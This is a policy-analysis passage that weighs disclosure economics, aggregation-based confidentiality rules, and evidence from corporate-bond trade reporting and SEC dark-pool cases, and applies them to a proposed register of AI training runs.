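A compulsory record would be unnecessary if developers had good enough reasons to publish the facts themselves, and according to a well-known argument, companies do. Suppose companies are worth anywhere from nothing to $100 million, spread evenly across that range, and each can prove its value for free. Investors would pay $50 million for a company that stayed silent, so every company worth more than that would disclose its value. The silent ones would then average $25 million, and those worth more than that would disclose too. This continues until only the worthless stay silent. Economists call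 this unravelling. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) describes the attitude it requires of buyers as "sophisticated skepticism", a phrase from earlier work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows how a cost of disclosure stops the process, even when no company has anything shameful to hide. If disclosure costs c, a company discloses only when its value minus c is more than investors would pay for a silent company. In the example, companies worth less than 2c stay silent. With a cost of $10 million, those are the companies worth less than $20 million, and investors value them at $10 million on average. If the cost is $30 million, 60% of companies stay silent, and at $50 million they all do.

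Disclosure may cost a company money by helping its competitors. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a company's own future cash flows. A training method that rivals could copy fits this definition.

Unravelling also fails if a company may be silent because it has nothing to report. Suppose half the companies in the example have no information about their value and can't prove that they have none. Even with free disclosure, informed companies worth less than about $41 million can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. A developer with no large training run would also struggle to prove that it had none, so an outsider learns little from a developer's silence.

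In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs a company the same amount whatever it reveals, whereas an AI developer can often release flattering facts and withhold those that would be costly to disclose. Investors in the model also agree about what counts as good news. An investor may welcome news of an enormous training run when a safety regulator does not, and then silence has no single worst interpretation that would pressure developers to disclose.

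A more ordinary obstacle is that every developer might want to read a register of training runs without being listed in it. Kyle (2013), in *Transparency*, a set of slides on market regulation, describes a similar incentive among traders, who gain from prompt disclosure of other people's trades and lose from disclosure of their own.

### How much a delay helps

None of these papers has a simple rule for how long to wait. The formula below is not from the literature. It assumes that a fact loses half its value in every period of length h, its half-life, so that after a delay d the fraction left is:

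2^(−d/h)

With a half-life of three months, a fact keeps a quarter of its value after six months and about 6% after a year.

A fact can lose its value to competitors and to the public at different rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that immediate publication would do 100 units of harm through competitors and 60 units of public good, and that the harm halves with every three months of delay and the good with every twelve.

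| Delay | Public benefit | Harm through competitors | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 3 months | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 months | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| 11 months | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 24 months | 15 | less than 1 | 15 |

In this case, delay makes an otherwise bad disclosure worthwhile, and the best delay is about eleven months. After that, the public loses more from further delay than the developer gains.

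Delay helps here only because the fact loses value faster for competitors than for the public. If both half-lives were three months, benefit and harm would shrink at the same rate, and the net figure would stay negative at any delay. If the fact lost value faster for the public, waiting would make the balance worse. That could easily happen with a record meant to warn people about a model before its release, since the warning is worth little afterward. A record meant for research on how much computation companies use would stay useful for years.

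Real facts don't lose value so smoothly. The fund's buying plan becomes harmless to disclose on the day the fund buys its last share, and a planned launch date on the day of the launch. For facts like these, a delay that ends with the event may work better than a fixed number of months.

### Totals from a handful of companies

Adding figures together seems a simpler protection. Statistical offices have long relied on it to publish figures such as the combined sales of a region's mining companies, but it fails when there are too few companies. If there are only two, each can subtract its own sales from the total to get the other's exactly, so offices usually require at least three.

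Combining three developers' reports may not be enough to hide the size of each run. Suppose three developers complete training runs of 1, 4 and 12 units, and a regulator publishes the total of 17. The second developer can subtract its own 4 to get 13, which is within 9% of the largest run. If the legal threshold for reporting is 1 unit, it also knows that the smallest run was at least 1, so the largest was at most 12, which is its actual size.

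The second-largest company is always the one to worry about, because it can take the most away from the total before guessing at the largest. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, a manual for statistical offices, cover the standard tests for this. Its chapter on business figures, *Magnitude tabular data*, recommends the p-percent rule, under which a total X is unsafe if

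X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ is the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest. The left side is the second company's error when it guesses at the first. In the example that error is 1, or 8.3% of 12, so the total fails the test if p is 10 and passes if p is 5. A cruder test, which asks only whether one company makes up more than 90% of the total, would have let it through, since 12 is just 71% of 17.

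Suppose five developers complete runs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units. The total is 20, and the same subtraction gives an estimate of 16 for the largest run, which is actually 10. That 60% error is fairly good protection, but the protection weakens if someone knows several of the figures, as a shared cloud supplier or investor might. Anyone who knows the runs of 2, 3 and 4 units can subtract all three and get 11. Developers that publish their own figures also weaken the protection for those that don't, because everyone can then subtract the published figures.

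Related totals can also undo the protection. If a regulator withholds one group's figure but publishes the overall total and every other group's figure, readers can find the missing number by subtraction, so the regulator has to withhold a second figure too. Revisions carry a similar risk, because if one late filing raises a total from 17 to 29, readers can infer that it reported a run of 12.

The handbook says offices must keep the value of p secret. In the three-developer example, someone who knew that the total had passed a 5% test could divide 13 by 1.05 and conclude that the largest run was at most 12.4. This secrecy is hard to arrange in a system like FINRA's, where the published rules include the cutoff of 200 trades a day. The handbook also warns that a company may refuse to answer a survey or give false answers if it expects competitors to work out its figures, much like the manager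 in Lew and Teo's model.

The p-percent rule applies the same test to a total whether it is a week or three years old. It also tests each table separately and assumes that the companies report truthfully.

Publishing less often may not solve the problem, because the rule counts companies, and a longer period may cover more runs without adding any companies. If the three developers repeated their runs every quarter, their annual figures would be 4, 16 and 48 units, totaling 68. The second developer would subtract its own 16 and get 52, still within 9% of the largest developer's 48.

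## What happened in markets when reporting rules changed

The models give conflicting predictions about whether publishing trades hurts dealers and their customers. Regulators have changed the rules often enough for economists to test these predictions, and the best evidence comes from US corporate bonds. Before 2002, most prices for these bonds were not published. Dealers bought bonds from one investor and sold them to another, and customers had no easy way to find out what anyone else had paid.

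On July 1, 2002, FINRA, then called the National Association of Securities Dealers, launched the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE). Dealers had to report trades in almost all corporate bonds from the first day, but FINRA published the reports for only about 520 bonds that year. It added the rest in stages (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2019, *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*).

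| Publication began | Bonds added | Dealers' deadline to report |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2002 | Investment-grade issues of $1 billion or more, and 50 high-yield bonds | 75 minutes |
| March 3, 2003 | Issues of $100 million or more rated A- or higher | 75 minutes |
| April 14, 2003 | 120 bonds rated BBB, chosen for a study | 75 minutes |
| October 1, 2004 | 9,558 bonds, mostly smaller issues | 30 minutes |
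| February 7, 2005 | 3,016 bonds, mostly high-yield | 30 minutes |

Investment-grade bonds come from borrowers that rating agencies expect to repay, and high-yield bonds come from riskier borrowers. For the last group, FINRA delayed reports of some trades above $1 million by two or four business days if the bond traded less than once a day on average. It ended those delays in January 2006. By then it had also cut the reporting deadline to 15 minutes.

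Arthur Levitt of the SEC, who supported the reporting rules, had expected them to increase trading and perhaps bring dealers new business. The Bond Market Association, the dealers' trade group, had warned that they would harm lower-rated and rarely traded bonds. Dealers who buy a large quantity of bonds have to resell them, and they feared that a public report of the purchase would lower the resale price.

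### Trading became cheaper

*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) compares insurance companies' trades before and after the launch of TRACE, the reporting system for corporate bond trades. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose trades FINRA published. They fell by about 20% for bonds whose trades it didn't publish, perhaps because the price of one bond helps a buyer judge the price of a similar one. Large dealers lost market share.

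Because the study compared the market before and after the rule, some of the savings it found may reflect a general improvement in the market, although it adjusted for changes in trading activity and interest-rate volatility. Asquith and colleagues later used a different method on insurers' trades and found no effect on costs from the first stage. The size of the early savings is therefore uncertain.

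*Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2005) uses a much larger sample of 6.6 million trades in 16,746 bonds, covering nearly every bond that traded regularly in 2003. It compares bonds whose trades were published with similar bonds whose trades were not, and also follows bonds as they moved from one group to the other. In both comparisons, publication saved customers roughly five basis points, or 0.05% of the value of a trade, which is $50 on a $100,000 purchase. The public traded about $2 trillion of bonds without publication that year, so publishing all of those trades would have saved at least $1 billion. The final version, *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (2007), extends the sample to January 2005 and again finds that costs fell when publication began.

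FINRA had chosen which bonds' trades to publish by size and credit rating, so the published and unpublished groups were never quite alike. To try to fix this, it commissioned a controlled experiment with the 120 BBB bonds. It published trades in 90 of them that traded actively and withheld trades in 90 bonds outside the group, matched by industry, age, maturity and how often they traded. The other 30 of the 120 seldom traded.

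Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) found that spreads fell on the newly published bonds relative to the others, except for very large trades. They attribute the savings to customers negotiating better once they saw what others had paid. Publication had no effect on spreads for bonds that traded very infrequently, and it didn't increase trading volume. The exception for very large trades is important because dealers most wanted to hide them. Publication doesn't seem to have made those trades more expensive.

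### The high-yield bonds

Neither the controlled experiment nor the earlier studies covered most of the risky, thinly traded bonds that dealers had worried about. Asquith and colleagues could include them because FINRA later released its records of unpublished trades, with a code for each dealer. For each stage after the first, they compared changes in bonds whose trades were newly published with changes over the same months in bonds whose publication status stayed the same.

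The researchers measured trading costs from round trips, in which a dealer buys a quantity of bonds and sells the same quantity within seven days. The dealer's gain on the two trades is the cost to the parties at either end. Publication cut this cost by 18.5% overall, or $241 on an average of $1,301. In the last stage, which was mostly high-yield bonds, it fell by $924, or 22.9%. Round trips account for only a little over a third of trades, but the daily spread of prices, which they could measure for almost all trades, also narrowed.

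The paper also reports a 71.1% fall in the number of trades in the last group. This is weak evidence of the collapse dealers had predicted, because most of the figure must come from a rise in trading among the comparison bonds. The bonds in the last group traded 0.332 times a day on average in the 90 days before publication and 0.315 times a day in the 90 days after, a drop of only 5%. Some of the comparison bonds were the huge issues from the first stage, which traded more than 15 times a day. A modest percentage rise in their trading can outweigh any change in a bond that trades once every three days.

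When Asquith and colleagues removed the first-stage bonds from the comparison, the fall shrank to 0.3%. When they kept those bonds but matched bonds by size and age, the fall was still 42%. The researchers regard the decline as real, but an estimate that depends this much on the comparison group only weakly supports the dealers' warning. The total value traded did not change significantly in any of the comparisons. Any decline came almost entirely from trades under $100,000, the small investors' trades that supporters of TRACE had expected to increase.

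In the last stage, a trade in one of the riskier, less frequently traded bonds could stay off the public record for days if it was worth more than $1 million. Dealers could have delayed publication by making more of their trades that large, but the number of large trades didn't rise. That is mildly encouraging for a register with a size threshold, though a developer could probably split a training run to stay under it more easily than a dealer could find a customer for twice as many bonds.

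### What dealers lost

Dealers were right that publication would cost them money. Asquith and colleagues estimate that it reduced customers' trading costs by $538 million to $605 million a year and dealers' revenue by $460 million to $695 million, depending on how they extend their results to the whole market. They suggest that this transfer may explain why such reforms have to be compulsory. The dark pools that ignored FINRA's voluntary scheme in 2010 had a similar reason not to disclose.

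Publishing trades affects dealers' risk as well as their revenue. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-Making* (Lewis and Schwert, 2021) compared each dealer's results over the same months in bonds of similar size and credit rating, some with published trades and some without. Publication cut the dealer's average profit, relative to the capital it had tied up, by about 24%, and reduced the risk of its portfolio by about as much.

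One reason is that dealers can learn from each other's trades. When most customers want to sell a bond, some of them may know bad news about the borrower, and a dealer that keeps buying at the old price will lose money. Once dealers could see each other's trades, they adjusted their prices sooner, and such one-sided orders hurt their profits 74% less. Dealers also traded with more counterparties. Lewis and Schwert conclude that publication may have left dealers better or worse off overall.

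*Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* (Bessembinder and Maxwell, 2008) reports that dealers' main complaint was that trading had become harder. Dealers had grown reluctant to hold bonds and no longer shared their research with customers. A measure of trading costs would miss the loss of research, because a customer who pays less for a bond but gets no research with it looks better off in the data.

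### Selling a block before the report appears

The dealers' strongest argument for delay was that they needed time to resell a block before other investors learned of it.

*Receiving Investors in the Block Market for Corporate Bonds* (Jacobsen and Venkataraman, 2023) studied 205,104 trades of more than $15 million each, made between 2002 and 2021. Dealers typically resold each block to three or four counterparties, in trades averaging $9 million. The researchers compared resales of the same block just before and just after the public report of the first trade. Investors who traded after the report got terms 5 to 11 basis points better, or $4,500 to $9,900 on an average resale, and the dealer earned correspondingly less.

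The delay helped the dealer at the expense of investors who didn't yet know about the block, and the original seller gained little. When FINRA began publishing trades, terms stayed about the same for investors who started a block trade, while investors on the other side of the dealer's resale got better terms. Investors who unknowingly bought part of a block still did at least as well as if they had sought a trade of that size themselves, which helps explain why they accepted the arrangement.

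When FINRA cut the reporting deadline in stages from 75 minutes to 15, dealers responded by reselling blocks faster. They placed about 20% of a block before the report came out, and they stayed in the business. They also tended to report the hardest blocks later within the time allowed, so trades reported early and late aren't directly comparable. A dealer might also discount the last part of a block just to get rid of it, whether or not the report is out.

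The municipal bond market had a much larger change in January 2005, when its regulator cut the reporting time from 24 hours to 15 minutes. According to Lewis and Schwert's summary, Chalmers, Liu and Wang (2020) found lower trading costs, more trading and better-connected dealers afterward. Brancaccio, Li and Schürhoff (2018) studied the same change and found less trading in uninsured bonds but not in insured ones, so any harm was in the riskier part of the market, as in the corporate bond market.

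### London tries several delays

Over the course of a decade, the London Stock Exchange repeatedly changed how long it delayed publishing large share trades. *Trade Transparency and the London Stock Exchange* (Board and Sutcliffe, 1996) explains that the delay was meant to give market makers time to unwind their positions.

Gemmill (1996), in *Transparency and liquidity*, compared 5,987 block trades under three rules. The exchange published trades immediately in 1987 and 1988, after 24 hours in 1989 and 1990, and after 90 minutes in 1991 and 1992. Gemmill found no gain in liquidity from delay. If secrecy lets dealers offer better prices, spreads should have been narrowest with the 24-hour delay, but their changes from year to year followed market volatility more closely than publication speed.

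He also found that prices reached their new level quickly under all three rules. With a 24-hour delay, prices had evidently adjusted to a block trade long before the trade was published. Perhaps the dealer revealed the trade by trying to resell the shares, in which case the delay was protecting information that was already getting out.

In January 1996 the exchange moved back toward faster publication. *The Proof of the Pudding* (Board and Sutcliffe, 2000) followed 60 large, medium and small companies through the change and found no harm to trading volume or spreads. Both London studies compare one period with another, without a group of shares that kept the old rule, so they are weaker evidence than the TRACE studies. But their findings agree with those of the TRACE studies, and market conditions are unlikely to have hidden serious damage each time.

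### Caps instead of delays

TRACE protects large trades mainly by capping the size it publishes. FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes and Transparency Protocols* shows that, as of March 2024, a trade of more than $5 million in an investment-grade corporate bond appears as "5MM+", and one of more than $1 million in a high-yield bond as "1MM+". Readers see the price and time at once, but they can't tell a $6 million trade from a $60 million one. FINRA releases the full amounts six months later, according to Asquith and colleagues.

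FINRA has applied these caps since 2002. The TRACE studies therefore measure what happens when a regulator publishes trades quickly but conceals the exact sizes of the largest ones. They can't show how much of the good result is due to the caps, or whether dealers would have coped as well without them.

FINRA discloses less about other kinds of debt. For the newest US Treasury bonds, it publishes individual trades at the end of the day, with displayed sizes capped at $50 million to $250 million. For collateralized mortgage obligations, securities built from pools of home loans, it publishes trades of $1 million or more only in weekly and monthly totals, and only if at least five trades were reported under at least two firms' codes. The totals for stocks in dark pools have no such minimum. The two-firm minimum is lower than the three firms that statistical offices usually require.

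In 2019 FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-12* proposed a one-year pilot that would have revealed the exact size of more trades but delayed reports of the largest. Markets Media reported that the caps on published trade size would have risen to $10 million for investment-grade bonds and $5 million for the rest. FINRA would have published smaller trades immediately and in full, and larger ones after 48 hours. The existing, lower caps were still in place five years later.

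The reporting deadline has hardly changed either. Dealers must report corporate bond trades as soon as practicable and within 15 minutes, and FINRA publishes each report on receipt. In September 2024 the SEC approved a one-minute limit for fully electronic trades, with more time for trades arranged by telephone or message and for firms that trade little. FINRA never put the new limit into effect. A year later, the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 6730* (2025) let FINRA keep the 15-minute limit.

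The objections in that order are mostly about the work of filing reports. A single block trade might be divided among tens of thousands of customer accounts, each needing its own report, and firms said their systems couldn't process them all in a minute. FINRA had found that firms already reported 82.9% of the affected trades within a minute, so the change would have sped up reporting only for the other 17.1%. Opponents of relaxing the requirement, including the fund manager Dimensional, argued that faster reports would reduce some traders' information advantage over others.

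The American Securities Association, an industry group, dropped its court challenge to the one-minute rule in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Securities Group Drops Challenge Over One-Minute Trade Reporting* (2025). Since June 8, 2026, FINRA has also let a firm that is both a broker and an investment adviser file one report when it divides an order among the accounts it manages, as FindKnowDo's *FINRA Streamlines Trade Reporting for Dual Broker-Dealer/Investment Advisers* explains. The report must include the number of accounts, and the size caps still apply.

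### Totals that point to one firm

The weekly dark-pool totals that FINRA began publishing in June 2014 would be the closest test of a delayed record that identifies who reported, but nobody appears to have measured whether they revealed investors' plans or changed trading costs. The rule covered every ATS at once, so researchers have no anonymous pools to compare with the rest. FINRA later expanded the data and reported industry support, which suggests that the totals caused no obvious disaster but is weak evidence of anything more.

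FINRA examined the risk of leaks before proposing similar totals for bonds. Its *ATS Fixed Income Trading Volume* (2019) describes monthly figures for each bond on each ATS, published after a three-month delay. Using trades from August 2016 to November 2018, FINRA calculated how many dealers would contribute to each figure. The median for corporate bonds was two. About 38% of corporate bond transactions, and 66% of transactions in bonds issued by government agencies and similar bodies, would have been associated with a single dealer.

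This happened in a market with more than 900,000 corporate bond trades a month. Those trades were spread across more than 20,000 bonds, so dividing them by bond and venue left very few in each group. A register of training runs would start with far fewer runs, and sorting them by size or type of model could be enough to make individual developers identifiable.

FINRA acknowledged that a reader might infer a dealer's trading from a total and exploit that knowledge when the dealer tried to reverse its position. It thought the three-month delay would reduce this risk, and noted that half of the lone corporate bond dealers had also traded the same bond with someone else, so the totals wouldn't show their full holdings. Still, it asked the industry whether to require a minimum level of activity before naming an ATS.

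### Positions that funds tried to hide

Dealers mostly want to hide inventory they will soon sell, while an investment fund may want to hide an idea. This makes the disclosure of fund holdings a closer match for AI research than dealers' trade reporting. Large US investment managers have 45 days after each quarter to disclose their holdings, or longer with the SEC's permission.

Frank, Poterba, Shackelford and Shoven (2004), in *Copycat Funds*, asked how much an imitator could earn by buying what expensive mutual funds had disclosed. In the 1990s, the original funds did better before fees, but the simulated copycats did about as well after fees because they had no research to pay for. Holdings disclosed after a delay of months were therefore still worth copying, though the study didn't count real copycats.

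Other investors may also trade ahead of a fund, and knowing what it owns helps them guess what it will have to sell. Shive and Yun found in *Are Mutual Funds Sitting Ducks?* (2013) that hedge funds profited by anticipating trades that mutual funds would have to make when their investors added or withdrew money. The pattern was stronger when mutual funds had to disclose their holdings every quarter.

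In May 2004, the SEC began requiring mutual funds to disclose their holdings every quarter instead of every six months. Agarwal, Mullally, Tang and Yang (2015), in *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that shares owned heavily by mutual funds became easier to trade, which benefited other traders. But the better-informed funds performed worse afterward, especially those that held companies that outsiders knew little about.

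*Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang, Tang and Yang, 2013) examined positions that managers had left out of their regular reports and disclosed later. These positions tended to involve mergers or other events in which private information is valuable. They outperformed for up to twelve months, and funds took longer than usual to build them. This supports the managers' case for secrecy, because the hidden positions seem to have been worth copying. It doesn't show what the funds would have lost without permission to hide them, since funds chose which positions to ask to hide.

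The delay that protected these funds was much longer than any in the bond market. A dealer can usually resell a bond within a day, so a delay of 15 minutes or a few hours covers much of the time the dealer is at risk, but a fund with a year-long strategy gets little protection from a 45-day delay.

### The effect on research

Lewis and Schwert found signs that TRACE may have made research less worthwhile for bond investors too. Riskier borrowers pay extra interest, called the credit spread, which should help predict which companies will default. Once FINRA published a bond's trades, the bond's credit spread predicted default over the next two years significantly less well.

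Public trade reporting may reduce the information in prices. An investor who has researched a company makes less money when everyone can see the resulting trades and react, so fewer people may do the research. Chen and Lu (2019) found that bond analysts issued fewer reports after TRACE began, although prices responded to each report more quickly.

The evidence is indirect because Lewis and Schwert observed prices and defaults but could not measure how much time anyone spent on research. Their sample of trades ends in 2006, and the bonds whose trades were newly published differed from the others in credit quality, which they could only partly control for. The fall in analysts' reports could also have another cause, since customers may need analysts less if public prices already reflect more of what investors know.

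Still, this loss is closer to what AI developers fear than a narrower spread on a bond. A developer funds research because it expects to profit from the results before others catch up. If disclosure shortens that lead, the developer may do less research, or do the same amount and hide more of it. Most of the trading-cost studies couldn't have detected such a change. Asquith and colleagues, for example, looked mainly at the 90 days on either side of publication, and a decline in research could take years to appear.

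The benefits of trade reporting don't carry over easily to training runs either. TRACE saved customers money because they could use published prices to see when a dealer was charging too much. A register of training runs would contain no prices, and few of its readers would be buying training runs. Its value would have to come from how the public or a regulator could use the information, which none of the market studies measured.

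The effects of a register would also depend on what it revealed. A bond report shows the price of a trade but not the analysis behind it. An entry with only the date and approximate size of a training run would similarly leave out the method, so a rival could learn that a developer had spent heavily but not how to repeat the work. The bond results are therefore more reassuring about such an entry than about one with technical details.

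Lewis and Schwert note that FINRA introduced TRACE in stages partly so that it could abandon the program if trading suffered. If it had, dealers could have gone back to trading in private the next day, with only their old trades exposed. A regulator could stop publishing new entries about training runs just as quickly, but competitors would keep any method they had already learned from earlier entries.

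## How dark pools and reporting firms leaked or distorted information

The best evidence on how firms misused customers' confidential information comes from enforcement cases. The market studies help little here because they measured what happened when firms reported trades as the rules required. Six cases that the SEC settled between 2011 and 2016 show several ways confidential information can leak from a dark pool.

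The SEC found that all six operators had broken the same two rules. The first requires an ATS to limit access to customers' confidential trading information to the employees who run the system or check that it follows the rules. The second requires an ATS to describe its operations to the SEC in a filing called Form ATS, which was confidential at the time, and to update the filing at least 20 days before a material change. ITG and Barclays admitted wrongdoing, while the other four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

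### Staff who could see the orders

The company that runs a dark pool can see orders that are hidden from the pool's customers. Liquidnet runs a pool in which large investors trade blocks of shares with each other. In 2009 it opened a separate desk for companies, their major shareholders and private equity firms. The SEC (2014) found that until late 2011, the desk's staff could see confidential information about the pool's customers. They told companies what kinds of investors had recently shown interest in their shares, including each investor's location, investment style and approximate assets. They also used the orders they could see in the pool to advise their own clients on when to trade.

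A description can identify an investor even if it omits the name. If a company hears that a Boston fund with about $40 billion and a preference for cheap shares has been buying its stock, it can probably guess which fund. An AI register that left out a developer's name but gave its location and budget would have the same weakness.

Other pools gave too many employees access to confidential information. According to the SEC (2015), UBS gave a full live view of waiting orders to 103 employees who neither ran its pool nor handled its compliance, most of whom worked in information technology. At ITG, at least 140 employees, including three hourly interns, could see customers' confidential information. The SEC did not accuse most of these employees of using what they saw, but giving them access broke the rule.

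From at least 2008 to August 2013, Credit Suisse's dark pool, Crossfinder, leaked data on waiting orders to the bank's order router, a program that determines where clients' trades go. The data left out customers' names but included the stock, size, price and whether the order was to buy or sell (SEC, 2016). The router therefore had information about orders that customers had sent directly to the pool.

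Until July 2011, a second Credit Suisse program used the same data to signal to outside exchanges' routers that someone in the pool wanted to buy or sell a particular stock. By default, it did this for brokers' orders but not for investors' orders, because the bank assumed that investors cared more about confidentiality. The bank generally didn't tell brokers that they could opt out. The program may still have exposed some investors, since a broker's order can be part of a pension fund's order.

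### Affiliates on the other side of the trade

Pipeline opened its dark pool in 2004 and advertised it as a refuge from "predators". When a customer placed a large order, the stock's symbol turned orange on the other customers' screens, without showing the price, the size or whether the customer was buying or selling. Customers expected to trade with one another, but according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), an affiliate owned by Pipeline's parent company took part in 97.5% of the pool's share volume in the first four months, and in about 80% from the launch to the end of 2009. Pipeline had created the affiliate so that early customers would find someone to trade with. It later changed the affiliate's name to hide the connection.

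The affiliate mostly had to guess what customers wanted. It studied market conditions and recent trades, placed test orders in Pipeline and other dark pools, and entered large numbers of orders that it cancelled immediately. It also had a data connection that let it record exactly when each stock turned orange and back. Pipeline refused to give at least one other customer the same connection because it feared that the customer would exploit it. When the affiliate decided that a customer was buying, it bought shares elsewhere and then tried to sell them to that customer in the pool.

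Pipeline's main measure of its own performance could miss what its affiliate's trading cost customers. It compared the price of each trade with the average market price in the 10 minutes before and after. Suppose a customer places a buy order when the price is $50, the affiliate's buying pushes the price to $50.05, and the trade happens at that price 15 minutes later. The price looks fair on Pipeline's measure, but the customer has paid an extra $2,000 on 40,000 shares. When performance was measured from the time customers placed their orders, they did worse trading with the affiliate than with each other, although the SEC acknowledged that other factors may have caused much of the difference.

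The affiliate's profits are also a poor measure of the harm, because a leak can make a customer pay more even when the firm exploiting it makes no profit. The affiliate lost about $19.7 million on its trading from 2004 to 2006 and made $18.4 million in 2008. Through 2010, its running costs exceeded its total trading gains.

After the settlement, most of Pipeline's clients said they were uncomfortable using the pool while the affiliate had access. Mondo Visione's *Pipeline Ends Affiliate's Role In Block Market, Will Divest* (2011) reports that Pipeline cut the affiliate off and decided to sell it.

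ITG told customers that it never traded for itself, but in April 2010 it started a secret trading desk called Project Omega. The SEC (2015) found that Omega received a live feed of orders that other brokers had sent to ITG's trading programs. The feed included each order's client, total size and unfilled amount. If a broker wanted to buy a stock with a best bid of $10.00 and a best offer of $10.02, Omega would buy it for $10.00 on a public market and sell it to the broker in ITG's pool for $10.02. Omega's staff checked that the brokers' orders were set to accept the worse price.

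ITG's compliance department had forbidden this in writing in April and June 2010. But the executive who ran Omega also oversaw the pool and the trading programs, and he misled the department about how Omega worked. He admitted the truth in December, when colleagues questioned him on the chief executive's behalf. ITG suspended Omega, removed the feeds and let it start again before the end of the month. The executive stayed in charge, and Omega kept choosing which brokers to trade with until ITG fired him and closed the desk in July 2011. ITG did not tell its customers or the SEC about any of this.

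Omega brought in only $2,081,304, about a sixth of a cent for each of the roughly 1.3 billion shares it traded. Even when the money at stake is small, a written barrier between departments does little good if one person works on both sides of it.

### Favored customers

Some operators passed valuable information to outsiders. In June 2010, UBS introduced an order type that let a customer bid a fraction of a cent above the best public bid. If that bid was $50.00, the customer could bid $50.002 and move ahead of everyone who had bid $50.00 earlier, at an extra cost of $2 per 1,000 shares. To prevent this kind of queue-jumping, SEC rules forbid orders priced in fractions of a cent for stocks at $1 or more.

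UBS promoted the order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders, which use computers to trade very rapidly. It never mentioned the order type to about eight of the roughly 35 customers already using the pool. One employee removed the instructions for the order type from an email to a prospective customer, partly because of an old business dispute.

In March 2011, UBS went further and sent one high-frequency firm a spreadsheet of thousands of that firm's own trades, showing which ones were with small investors' orders. The spreadsheet named nobody, but the firm wanted to adjust its programs to trade with small investors more often. In Kyle's terms, the firm would have been learning to find the noise traders.

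Credit Suisse ran a system called Crosslink that alerted two high-frequency trading firms to specific client orders, including the stock, the number of shares and the price. The firms could learn about an order without having to trade against it. Between May 2009 and December 2012, Crosslink handled about 19.1 million trades, averaging about 430 shares each. The SEC found that the bank's reports to clients described these as trades with outside brokers and did not name the other party.

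Several pools also offered customers less protection from fast traders than they advertised. Barclays rated customers from 0 (most aggressive) to 5 (least aggressive) and let them refuse to trade with chosen groups. It sometimes moved aggressive customers, including its own market-making desk, into groups 4 and 5, so customers who had blocked aggressive traders traded with them anyway. Most of its manual overrides moved customers into more aggressive groups, but Barclays did not adequately disclose these overrides. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016) reprints the SEC's summary of the case.

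Barclays' marketing also included a chart of its "top 100 participants". In October 2012 Barclays deleted its largest aggressive customer from the chart, which it kept using until May 2014. According to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016), Barclays also falsely claimed to police the pool continuously and to run weekly surveillance reports.

Credit Suisse had a similar scoring system and called it objective, although its staff could override the scores. It also scored each stream of orders separately, so a firm with one stream in the worst category could keep trading through another.

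### What a completed trade reveals

Information can also leak when nobody breaks a rule, because each side of a trade learns that someone wanted the opposite. Suppose a trader offers 100 shares in a dark pool and they sell immediately. If several more small offers sell just as fast, there is probably a large buyer. The trader can then buy shares on the exchanges and sell them to the large buyer at a higher price.

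At $50 a share, the first test ties up only $5,000. Pipeline tried to discourage such tests by setting a minimum order of 10,000, 25,000 or 100,000 shares, depending on the stock. With a minimum of 25,000 shares, the test would tie up $1.25 million. But Pipeline also consulted its affiliate about the minimums and kept some low partly to reduce the affiliate's risk.

Project Omega made similar use of a second feed, which showed when ITG's customers traded in dark pools run by other companies. If a customer sold a stock in one of these pools at $10.01, halfway between the public bid and offer, Omega inferred that more buyers might be waiting there. It then bought the stock for $10.00 on a public market and tried to sell it in that pool for $10.01. The customer's trade thus exposed an unknown buyer who may never have dealt with ITG.

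FINRA's *Reporting of Information Relating to OTC Trades in NMS Stocks* (2016) limits one kind of early access to trade data by barring firms from releasing a trade to others before they report it. A dark pool may still immediately tell the customer whose order it filled. FINRA based the restriction on an SEC rule about the fair distribution of market data, which the SEC had enforced against an exchange in 2012.

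A pool may also send the trade to the reporting facility and to its customers at the same time, even if the customers receive it first. An earlier SEC estimate found that combining reports for the tape took an average of 5 to 10 milliseconds, so customers often could receive the trade first. FINRA's first draft, in 2014, would have stopped firms from disseminating a trade before they reported it. After industry comments, FINRA changed the test to when the firm releases the information.

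The notice covers only completed trades, so it would not have stopped Pipeline's affiliate, Omega's first feed or Crosslink, which all involved orders still waiting to be filled.

### Errors in the record

A public record can mislead people even if it reveals no secrets. Suppose again that a pool trades 310,000 shares of a stock in a week, including the pension fund's 40,000.

| Error in reporting the fund's trade | Effect on the tape | Pool's weekly total |
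|---|---|---|
| The report is an hour late | The trade appears out of order, marked late | 310,000 |
| The price was set earlier, but the report lacks the code for this | An old price looks current | 310,000 |
| Nobody reports the trade | No entry | 270,000 |
| Both brokers report the trade | 80,000 shares seem to have traded | 350,000 |

A pool's weekly total can be correct even when the tape is misleading. It can also be correct if the pool leaves out one trade and counts another of the same size twice. Finding a missing trade requires a second record from someone else, such as the other broker's books or the audit trail.

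Poor record-keeping makes such checks harder. UBS failed to keep some of the data on its pool's orders for at least two periods between August 2008 and November 2010. The missing data included whether an order had used a setting that blocked fast traders. UBS began offering this setting in March 2010, but only to clients of its own trading programs. Many of the pool's other customers didn't learn about it until July 2012.

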